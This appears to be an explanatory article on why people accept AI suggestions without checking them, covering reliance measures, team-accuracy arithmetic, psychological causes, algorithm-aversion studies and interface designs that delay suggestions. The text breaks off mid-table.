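# Overreliance on AI suggestions in guided tasks: which interface designs keep people checking

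## What counts as relying too much on an AI's suggestion?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's suggestion when the suggestion is wrong. Researchers study it in guided tasks, where an AI proposes answers, edits or steps and a person decides what to do with them. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan beside a software diagnosis and an office worker approving an AI's changes to a spreadsheet. In many such settings the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, and an organisation that depends on this needs to know how often the person catches them.

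A small experiment with hotel reviews shows what researchers can count to measure reliance on an AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people online to sort reviews into genuine and fake. Paid writers had produced the fakes, so the researchers knew the right answer for every review. For each of sixteen reviews, participants first gave a verdict unaided, then saw a line such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake", and could keep or change their verdict. Every correct final answer earned a bonus of 12 cents. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the sixteen so that half of its verdicts were wrong, which gave them enough mistakes to study.

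### The four outcomes

When the AI labels a review as fake, for example, the label is right or wrong, and the participant accepts or rejects it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) name these four combinations in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Correct adherence | Wrong override (underreliance) |
| Suggestion is wrong | Wrong adherence (overreliance) | Correct override |

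Two rates measure how a person relies on an AI over many suggestions. The adherence rate is the share of right suggestions the person accepts, and the override rate is the share of wrong suggestions the person rejects. Someone who accepts everything has an adherence rate of 100% and an override rate of zero, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse. Appropriate reliance means accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, so it requires both rates to be high. Only a person who can tell right suggestions from wrong ones will achieve this.

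Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can easily rely on advice they don't trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best course. Counting how often people accept wrong suggestions is therefore a better measure of overreliance than a questionnaire about trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reaches much the same conclusion.

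An older name for part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, even when the other evidence is correct. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s while studying how pilots use cockpit aids, and other researchers applied it to control rooms and intensive care. Researchers distinguish commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no warning of it.

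Overreliance in a guided task corresponds to the commission error. An omission leaves no suggestion to accept or reject, so it does not fit in the table of four outcomes. This gap matters when the AI's output is a long document with a missing paragraph.

Researchers define "overreliance" differently. It can mean accepting a wrong suggestion, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues use the word only when a person first answers correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. By their definition, a participant who mistook a fake review for a genuine one, and then saw the AI agree, has not over-relied, because the AI only confirmed an existing mistake. They restrict the term because they think it matters ethically whether the AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it alone.

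Schoeffer and colleagues say a person over-relies when they accept a larger share of suggestions than the share that is right. If the AI is right seven times in ten, accepting eight suggestions is overreliance and accepting seven is not, even if those seven include all three of the wrong ones. This makes the definition a poor fit for studying whether people check. The plain usage suits that purpose better, though some of the errors it counts would have happened without any AI. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten followed the traditional view, ten followed Schemmer's, and two sorted outcomes by whether the AI's influence on the user was helpful or harmful.

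### Why accepting most suggestions is usually sensible

Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on automation, point out that participants who have no idea which of the AI's suggestions are wrong should not accept fewer of them as a precaution. If the AI's errors follow no pattern a person could recognise, that person should always follow an AI that does better on average than they do, and never follow one that does worse. Judging case by case helps only when the person can recognise at least some of the errors.

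For tasks with two options, Schoeffer and colleagues turn the point into a formula. Let the AI be right with probability *p*, and let the person accept a share *a* of its suggestions without regard to their quality. The expected accuracy of the final decisions is

(1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) · *a*

When people accept suggestions at random, their accuracy rises with the share they accept, *a*, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting 70% of suggestions at random gives an accuracy of 58%, and accepting all of them gives 70%.

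By the same arithmetic, when an AI is right 90% of the time, even a very skilled checker who accepts fewer than 80% of its suggestions cannot do better than the AI alone. Only one suggestion in ten is wrong, so if the checker rejects more than two in ten, most of the rejected suggestions must be right.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show whether a person relies too much on an AI, because careful and careless people both accept most of a good system's suggestions. They differ on the wrong suggestions, which are rare when the system is good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and treats the ability to tell one case from another separately. It compares a person's performance with the payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker would expect in the same task,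 and assigns separate losses to following the AI too often or too seldom and to failing to tell the cases apart.

A good score also proves little if the experiment is short. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who gets ten suggestions, seven of them right, and accepts seven at random. That person has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI, and would then look like a useful check on it.

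### Errors of fact and shifts of opinion

The question of whether a hotel review is fake has a correct answer, but many questions people ask an AI are personal or moral, such as whether to forgive a friend or how severe a punishment should be. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that such questions may have no single objectively correct answer. It also cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent.

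The four outcomes do not apply to such cases, since nobody can sort the suggestions into right and wrong. A researcher can still measure how far the person's view shifted. But a shift is not in itself a fault, because people who ask for advice mean to be open to it. Whether a shift is objectionable depends on other things, such as whether the person knew that someone had set up the AI to push one side.

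Many guided tasks mix the two kinds of influence. An AI that redrafts a letter of complaint may get a date wrong and also make the tone harsher than the sender would have chosen. Letting the wrong date through is overreliance, while accepting the harsher tone is a shift of opinion or taste. Research has dealt mainly with errors like the wrong date. Raees and Papangelis observe that existing measures come mostly from classification tasks with fixed answers, and that generative AI may need different ones because its outputs often have no fixed answer.

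### How researchers measure the influence

The simplest measure of overreliance is agreement with wrong advice:

wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown

One measure of overreliance is the share of wrong AI suggestions that participants accept, or one minus the override rate. To calculate it, researchers need only a set of suggestions they know to be wrong. But the measure doesn't distinguish participants who deferred to the AI from those who already held the same mistaken view.

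Measures called over-reliance can also have different denominators, which matters when comparing studies. In their list of formulas, Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases in which person and AI first disagreed. If a participant sees 25 wrong suggestions and accepts ten, the simple measure gives 10/25, or 40%. If the same participant had first answered correctly in four of those ten cases, and had initially disagreed with the AI on 30 items in all, their formula gives 4/30, or about 13%.

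When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

(final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI suggest 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. If the true value is 50, this person began ten too low and ended ten too high, so the advice changed the estimate a lot without making it more accurate. The measure does not require a true value, so researchers can also use it for opinions, such as how severe a punishment should be on a scale of 0 to 100, but they then cannot tell whether the advice improved the answer. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice.

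The third approach is a pair of measures, which Schemmer and colleagues designed to remove the coincidences. It looks only at cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's suggestion differ in correctness:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

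In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 29.6% on the first measure and 71.9% on the second, self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But it also means that participants switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right (29.6%), and the standard error on each score is about three points. They seem to have mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong, which the self-reliance score alone would not show. Their accuracy fits this reading, since it was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

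Both the pair and the weight of advice require participants to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may stick to their first answer. Asking for a first answer is also one of the designs that might keep people checking, so measuring reliance this way may change it. This concern applies to most of the literature, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure of this kind.

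### What a change in reliance does to accuracy

A design that raises the override rate will often lower the adherence rate too, because warier people also reject more correct suggestions. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on both rates and on how good the AI is.

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *x* the adherence rate and *y* the override rate. In a task with two options, a person can reach the right final answer in two ways. The AI may be right and the person accepts, which happens in a share *p* · *x* of all cases. Or the AI may be wrong and the person rejects, which happens in a share (1 − *p*) · *y*, and since only one other option exists, that option is the right one. Adding the two gives the accuracy of person and AI together:

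team accuracy = *p* · *x* + (1 − *p*) · *y*

With three or more options, the second term shrinks because a person can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. The weights explain how accuracy can rise without better checking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found gains that came from people following a mostly right AI more often.

People can rely too much on an AI and still lose accuracy by rejecting its suggestions. Schoeffer and colleagues broke down the results of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. In one condition, participants accepted about 85% of the right suggestions and rejected only about 13% of the wrong ones, which is severe overreliance. Their final accuracy was 61.5%. They would have scored higher, about 67%, by accepting everything, because about seven in ten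 of the suggestions they rejected were right.

Now consider an invented design, perhaps an extra confirmation step, that makes people warier. Before the change they accept 95% of right suggestions and reject 30% of wrong ones. Afterwards they accept 85% of the right ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they catch twice as many of the AI's errors. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the sums are:

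- before: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.7125 + 0.0750 = 0.7875
- after: 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.6375 + 0.1500 = 0.7875

The decisions are no better on average, because for every thousand suggestions people now accept 75 fewer wrong ones but also reject 75 more right ones. A study that reported only overreliance would show a large improvement, because agreement with wrong advice fell from 70% to 40%.

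The same change in behaviour has quite different effects with a weaker or a stronger AI.

| AI accuracy | Team accuracy before | Team accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | +10 points |
| 75% | 78.75% | 78.75% | 0 |
| 95% | 91.75% | 83.75% | −8 points |

In general, the design improves accuracy only if the gain in the override rate is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the loss in the adherence rate. That factor is 1 for an AI that is right half the time, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. The invented design raises the override rate by 30 points and lowers the adherence rate by 10, so it breaks even at 75%. In the bottom row, the team does worse than the AI alone even before the change, and the added caution widens the gap.

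This design helps people somewhat to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, since it adds more rejections among the wrong ones than among the right ones. General suspicion does not. If people reject a further 10 in every 100 suggestions regardless of quality, they lose nothing when the AI is 50% accurate, 5 points when it is 75% accurate and 9 points when it is 95% accurate. A blanket warning that works as intended therefore does more harm as the AI improves.

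These calculations assume that people behave the same way whatever the AI's quality, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to over-rely on a highly skilled AI and under-rely on a less skilled one. The table therefore shows the effect of a fixed change in behaviour, not a forecast for a particular product.

The other assumption is that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than one who rejects a correct diagnosis and orders another test. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the invented design is still worth having if accepting a wrong suggestion is more than about 6.3 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Plain accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported, weights the two mistakes equally. Schoeffer and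 colleagues show how to replace it with a score that weights them differently.

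## Why do people follow AI guidance without checking it?

People followed wrong advice from machines long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator and watch a set of gauges. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events on the gauges and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a step that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

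A glance at the gauges would have prevented these errors. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people skip such checks, and most of the experiments fit more than one.

### Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice. People weigh the costs and benefits of working on the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. In a simplified form, checking a suggestion is worthwhile if

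(1 − *p*) · *d* · *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the AI's accuracy, *d* is the chance that a check catches and corrects a wrong suggestion, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and *c* is the effort the check takes.

In the hotel-review experiment, a correct answer earned 12 cents. Suppose a participant believes the AI is right 86% of the time and expects to spot half of its errors by checking. Checking one verdict then gains them 0.14 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.84 cents on average. If they value their time at $10 an hour, a check that takes longer than about three seconds isn't worth making.

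Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and reward of checking an AI in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze while a simulated AI proposed one. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the payment for a correct answer all affected how often people accepted a wrong exit. This is good evidence that overreliance is not a fixed flaw of human thinking, and it implies that designers can reduce it by making suggestions easier to check.

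Anyone can verify a maze exit by tracing the path, but a patient reading an AI's summary of a medical study may be unable to verify it with reasonable effort. To decide whether checking is worth the effort, people also need some idea of how often the AI is wrong, and they often have none.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect of stakes in a follow-up study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants made fewer errors with the aid when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The psychologists traced the missed events to lapses of vigilance, and the wrong actions partly to participants' belief that the aid's judgment was better than their own.

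### People judge the system as a whole

One explanation draws on dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thought from slow, deliberate thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people seldom think analytically about each suggestion. Instead, they form a general rule about when to follow the AI, such as "it is usually right", and apply it quickly. They may then treat even the AI's explanation of a suggestion only as a further sign that the system is competent.

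Participants in the hotel-review study seem to have applied a general, sceptical rule to the AI's suggestions rather than judging each one, since they switched to its answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a more extreme form they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator, where a person deliberately hands over one defined task.

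Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Some participants worked alone, while others had a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

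Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The chatbot therefore led participants into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Using it also raised their confidence, even when they got the answer wrong.

People who had sensibly decided to rely on the chatbot would produce much the same swings in accuracy that Shaw and Nave interpret as a sign of surrender. On these figures, the chatbot raises average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, where 25*p* equals 15(1 − *p*). Most people's everyday experience would suggest that chatbots are right much more often than that, and nobody had warned participants that this one had hidden instructions to give wrong answers.

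The other two experiments tested the effort explanation more strictly. In one, participants worked against the clock. In the other, they earned money for each correct answer and were told after each question whether they had got it right. Payment and feedback seem to have weakened the effect somewhat, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. If people skip checks only because checking isn't worth the effort, one might expect money and prompt feedback to help more, although the payments may have been too small.

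Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its answers without checking them. So were those with lower fluid intelligence or a lower need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This pattern doesn't help decide between Shaw and Nave's theory and the effort account, because both predict it. Under the effort account, thinking is a greater burden for people who find it hard or unpleasant.

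### An early suggestion becomes the starting point

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep a judgment close to the first value they considered. In the classic demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

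An AI's suggestion usually contains information about the task, unlike the random number from a wheel that anchored people's estimates about Africa. Moving towards the suggestion can therefore be sensible, and a high weight of advice doesn't by itself show anchoring. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that people need time to adjust away from an anchor, and found that giving people longer to decide made them less likely to stay with the AI's wrong predictions. However, extra time also lets people check more thoroughly, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of anchoring from that of effort.

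Writing shows more clearly how an early suggestion takes over, because the writer often has no answer yet when it appears. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write a short opinion piece about social media's effect on society. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a GPT-3-based assistant proposed a continuation inside the text. The researchers had instructed the assistant to be either favourable or critical. Straight after the task, they interviewed each writer, replaying the session and stopping at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking. They disclosed the assistant's instructions only after the interview.

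Several writers told Bhat and colleagues that the AI's suggestions arrived before they had finished forming their own thoughts. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. The same writer found it easier to read a sentence and decide whether they agreed with it than to come up with one. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", in which people consider whether they agree with the suggestion instead of what they think about the subject.

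Writers did not need to agree strongly with a suggestion to accept it. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Suggestions could also influence writers who rejected them. Two writers who disagreed with the assistant argued against its points, and so ended up writing about the topics it had raised.

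Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier, similar experiment. People who wrote with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without AI. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connection. The assistant supplied about 31% of the text on average, but writing with it took only about 7.5% less time. Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session, and the researchers estimate that writers spent at least 37 to 42 of those seconds evaluating them.

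This doesn't fully fit the explanation that people follow AI to save themselves work. These writers did put effort into the suggestions, but they mostly considered whether a sentence was acceptable and gave little thought to what they would have written instead. Since the essays had no correct answer, the study shows a shift in content rather than overreliance in the strict sense. The same habit would be harmful in a task with right answers, where having no objection to a suggestion is a much weaker test than whether it is true.

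### Fluent text sounds knowledgeable

Some of the writers took good prose as a sign of expertise. One thought the vocabulary and sentence structure resembled those of someone who had researched the topic, and added "that's why I kinda started believing in it". Another called the assistant's writing superior "whether it's negative or positive". This inference is fair with people, because someone who writes precisely about a subject has often studied it. It is much less reliable with a language model, which can write false sentences as fluently as true ones.

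The interviews cannot establish that polished prose caused people to accept the text. Writers may have accepted a sentence because they agreed with it, then praised its style afterwards. The evidence is firmer for length, a related cue. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A direct test of fluency would vary the quality of the prose while keeping the content and length the same.

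### Early successes make people stop reading

One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues read every suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then began pressing Tab to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. A second writer described a similar change.

Four correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence that a system is reliable. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of probability, someone who started with no idea of the system's quality should still expect about one in six of its next answers to be wrong.

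The writers still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One noticed drifting away from a neutral position but was comfortable with it because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". But people cannot know whether they disagree with a sentence they have not read. When writers did go back and edit, they often changed the wording and kept the idea. Making changes easy to undo may therefore make people less careful when they accept them, which matters for any interface that relies on later review.

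Three of the 19 did not relax. They found the assistant a constant intrusion because its opinions, originality or style did not suit them. One of them, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

An experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, supports the idea that early experience with a system affects how much people rely on it. Participants checked whether people in cooking videos were following kitchen rules, with help from software that recognised the activities in the videos. Some participants began with rules that the software handled well, and others with rules that it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated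 what it could do.

Seeing a guide perform badly does not always make people more careful about following it. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, performing badly for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot directed people towards an unfamiliar exit, and all 26 followed it, although they could have left the way they had come in. In small follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the door they had used to enter.

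Some participants may have assumed that a university experiment would not put them in real danger. The participants also had to act quickly, with a machine presented as an emergency guide. So the result may reflect urgency and apparent authority more than how people treat a fallible adviser when they have time to think.

### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

People who have time to think and an alternative to choose can react to failure in the opposite way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants whether to tie their bonus to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. People who rejected the algorithm were turning down advice that would have served them better, which is underreliance.

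A large body of research on algorithm aversion seems to contradict much of what the experiments on overreliance found. This is partly because people's choice of an adviser doesn't reliably predict how they treat a piece of advice once they have it.

In November 2026, the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, published three experiments on this question, involving more than 1,250 people, in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report on the work, most participants first said they would rather have financial advice from a person than from an AI. They then looked at ways to invest money, with real gains and losses at stake, and made a provisional decision. Next they received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change the amount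 they invested.

In all three of Musso and Kappes's experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a given recommendation looks useful.

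The researchers did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so the experiments show that the advice influenced people but cannot show that they relied on it too much. Musso and Kappes (2023) described two earlier experiments, in which 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game and 578 people played 26. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on two studies with the same total of 716 participants, reports a similar overall result. It adds that people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred, so the averages may understate how much strong preferences matter.

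Two other investment studies had similar results. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, and they followed ChatGPT's more often. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

The other study, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), shows how this can do harm. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of optimal choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less effect. Because the task had a right answer, the drop of almost 30 points is plainly overreliance.

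People's ratings of an AI can also fail to show how much it influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it framed its arguments around the participant's demographic background and values, 59.2% of participants reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it gave the same evidence and recommendation without that framing. Participants said they felt more influenced by the framed arguments, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Those whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. No ranking was objectively right, so these were changes of opinion.

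People can also prefer AI advisers without being more influenced by them. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reports that participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. The AI advisers also offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between people who talked to an AI, people who talked to another person and people who received no advice. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that people already know how they feel about giving to charity, whereas many are unsure how to compare two funds.

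*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, provides some of the best evidence that people distrust AI. Customers followed AI advice more closely when a human adviser was involved. The business school HEC puts the difference at 15.5 percentage points and says it was larger for riskier decisions. Customers did not think the joint advice was better, but they seem to have found the presence of a person reassuring. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that aversion affects only the choice of adviser. Unlike most laboratory participants, these customers already had an alternative to relying on a machine alone, and possibly more to lose.

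People's willingness to follow AI advice also depends on the subject of the decision. In one study from *Robo-investment aversion*, participants showed no overall aversion to algorithms, with 52% choosing an algorithm's advice and 48% a human's. But the share choosing the algorithm was 56.5% for ordinary stocks and 47.8% for controversial ones. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which people preferred human experts to AI in both finance and health care, but more strongly in health care. They also trusted medical professionals more than financial ones, so the stronger preference in health care may reflect trust in doctors as much as doubt about AI.

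People are therefore most likely to distrust AI advice when they choose between advisers in advance, when they have just seen the machine fail and can turn to a human they trust, or when the decision feels risky or morally charged. They are more likely to defer when they already have a specific recommendation in front of them, it looks competent or fits their circumstances, and they have no quick way to test it. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* adds that people use advice more when they believe the adviser is an expert, and that this belief can extend to the company behind the AI.

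A guided task usually resembles the second situation. The organisation or the software has already chosen the adviser, and the suggestion appears on the screen before the user can say whether they want it.

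## Does it help to hold the suggestion back?

A suggestion that appears before people have thought about a problem can become their starting point, so one remedy is to show it later. Designers do this in three main ways. An on-demand suggestion stays hidden until the user asks for it, usually by pressing a button. An answer-first design shows the suggestion only after the user has answered, and then lets the user change that answer. A delay makes the user wait a fixed time before the suggestion appears.

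All three are cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Much of the research on using these steps with AI builds on one experiment from 2021.

### The food experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement from a second list, aiming for one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. One ingredient in each meal had far more carbohydrates than the rest, so the first choice had a clear right answer. A participant guessing at random would pick that ingredient about 10%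 of the time and make the best complete swap about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest in carbohydrates, even though that one contained few. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could notice the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph.

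Participants answered two blocks of twelve scored questions, using a different interface for each block, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block. Some interfaces offered no AI. Two ordinary ones showed the suggestion immediately and explained it with figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs held back the same suggestion and explanation until participants clicked a button, gave a first answer, or waited 30 seconds.

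| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found the best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people given ordinary explanations. The forcing designs raised that 8% to 27%, closing a little under half of the gap. Agreement with the wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. Agreement with the complete swap fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference small enough to be chance.

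Overall performance did not clearly improve. Under the team-accuracy formula, a 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should add almost five points to the total, but the total rose by only one. This implies that people with forcing designs did about five points worse when the AI was right. The estimate is rough, since each average has a standard error of two or three points, but it fits the usual pattern in which warier people also reject good suggestions.

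The three forcing designs (a button, a delay and answering first) did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so the experiment isn't evidence for choosing one over another. Their effects may still differ, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the evidence is weaker than summaries usually suggest. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs slightly lower than the ordinary ones for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs more complex, though no more difficult. The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted their interface more did worse when the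 AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI might well accept more of its mistakes whatever the interface looks like.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a retrospective in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, says that participants disliked the interventions, which is a stronger claim than these averages support. It also quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate some friction and consumers to abandon products that impose it. That is plausible, but the food experiment involved neither group.

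The benefits were uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median on need for cognition, a measure of how much people like to think hard. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of best complete swaps from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, the share went from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between people with high and low need for cognition.

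The size of that gap depends on the measure. For finding the right ingredient, people who enjoy thinking (the high group) went from 8% to 29% and the low group from 9% to 26%, which is nearly the same gain. With ordinary explanations, the high group accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group, which made more mistakes of its own instead. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the low group's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues infer that people with a low need for cognition might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them.

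All of this evidence comes from one low-stakes task. Participants earned $2.50, with a $3 bonus for only the best performer in each batch, so careful checking earned almost no one extra money. The forcing designs may have worked partly by making carelessness less convenient, and they might help less where people already have a reason to check.

### People press the button

Experiments from July 2026 give little support to either of two ways that showing AI suggestions only on request might protect people: they may not ask for one, or asking may make them more critical.

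*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, because a language model is likely to make up answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

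In one experiment with 843 people, those who had AI could press a button to see its answer. In a separate experiment with 853 people, the answer appeared automatically. Both experiments included groups without AI. Both also included groups who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| How the advice appeared | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
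|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

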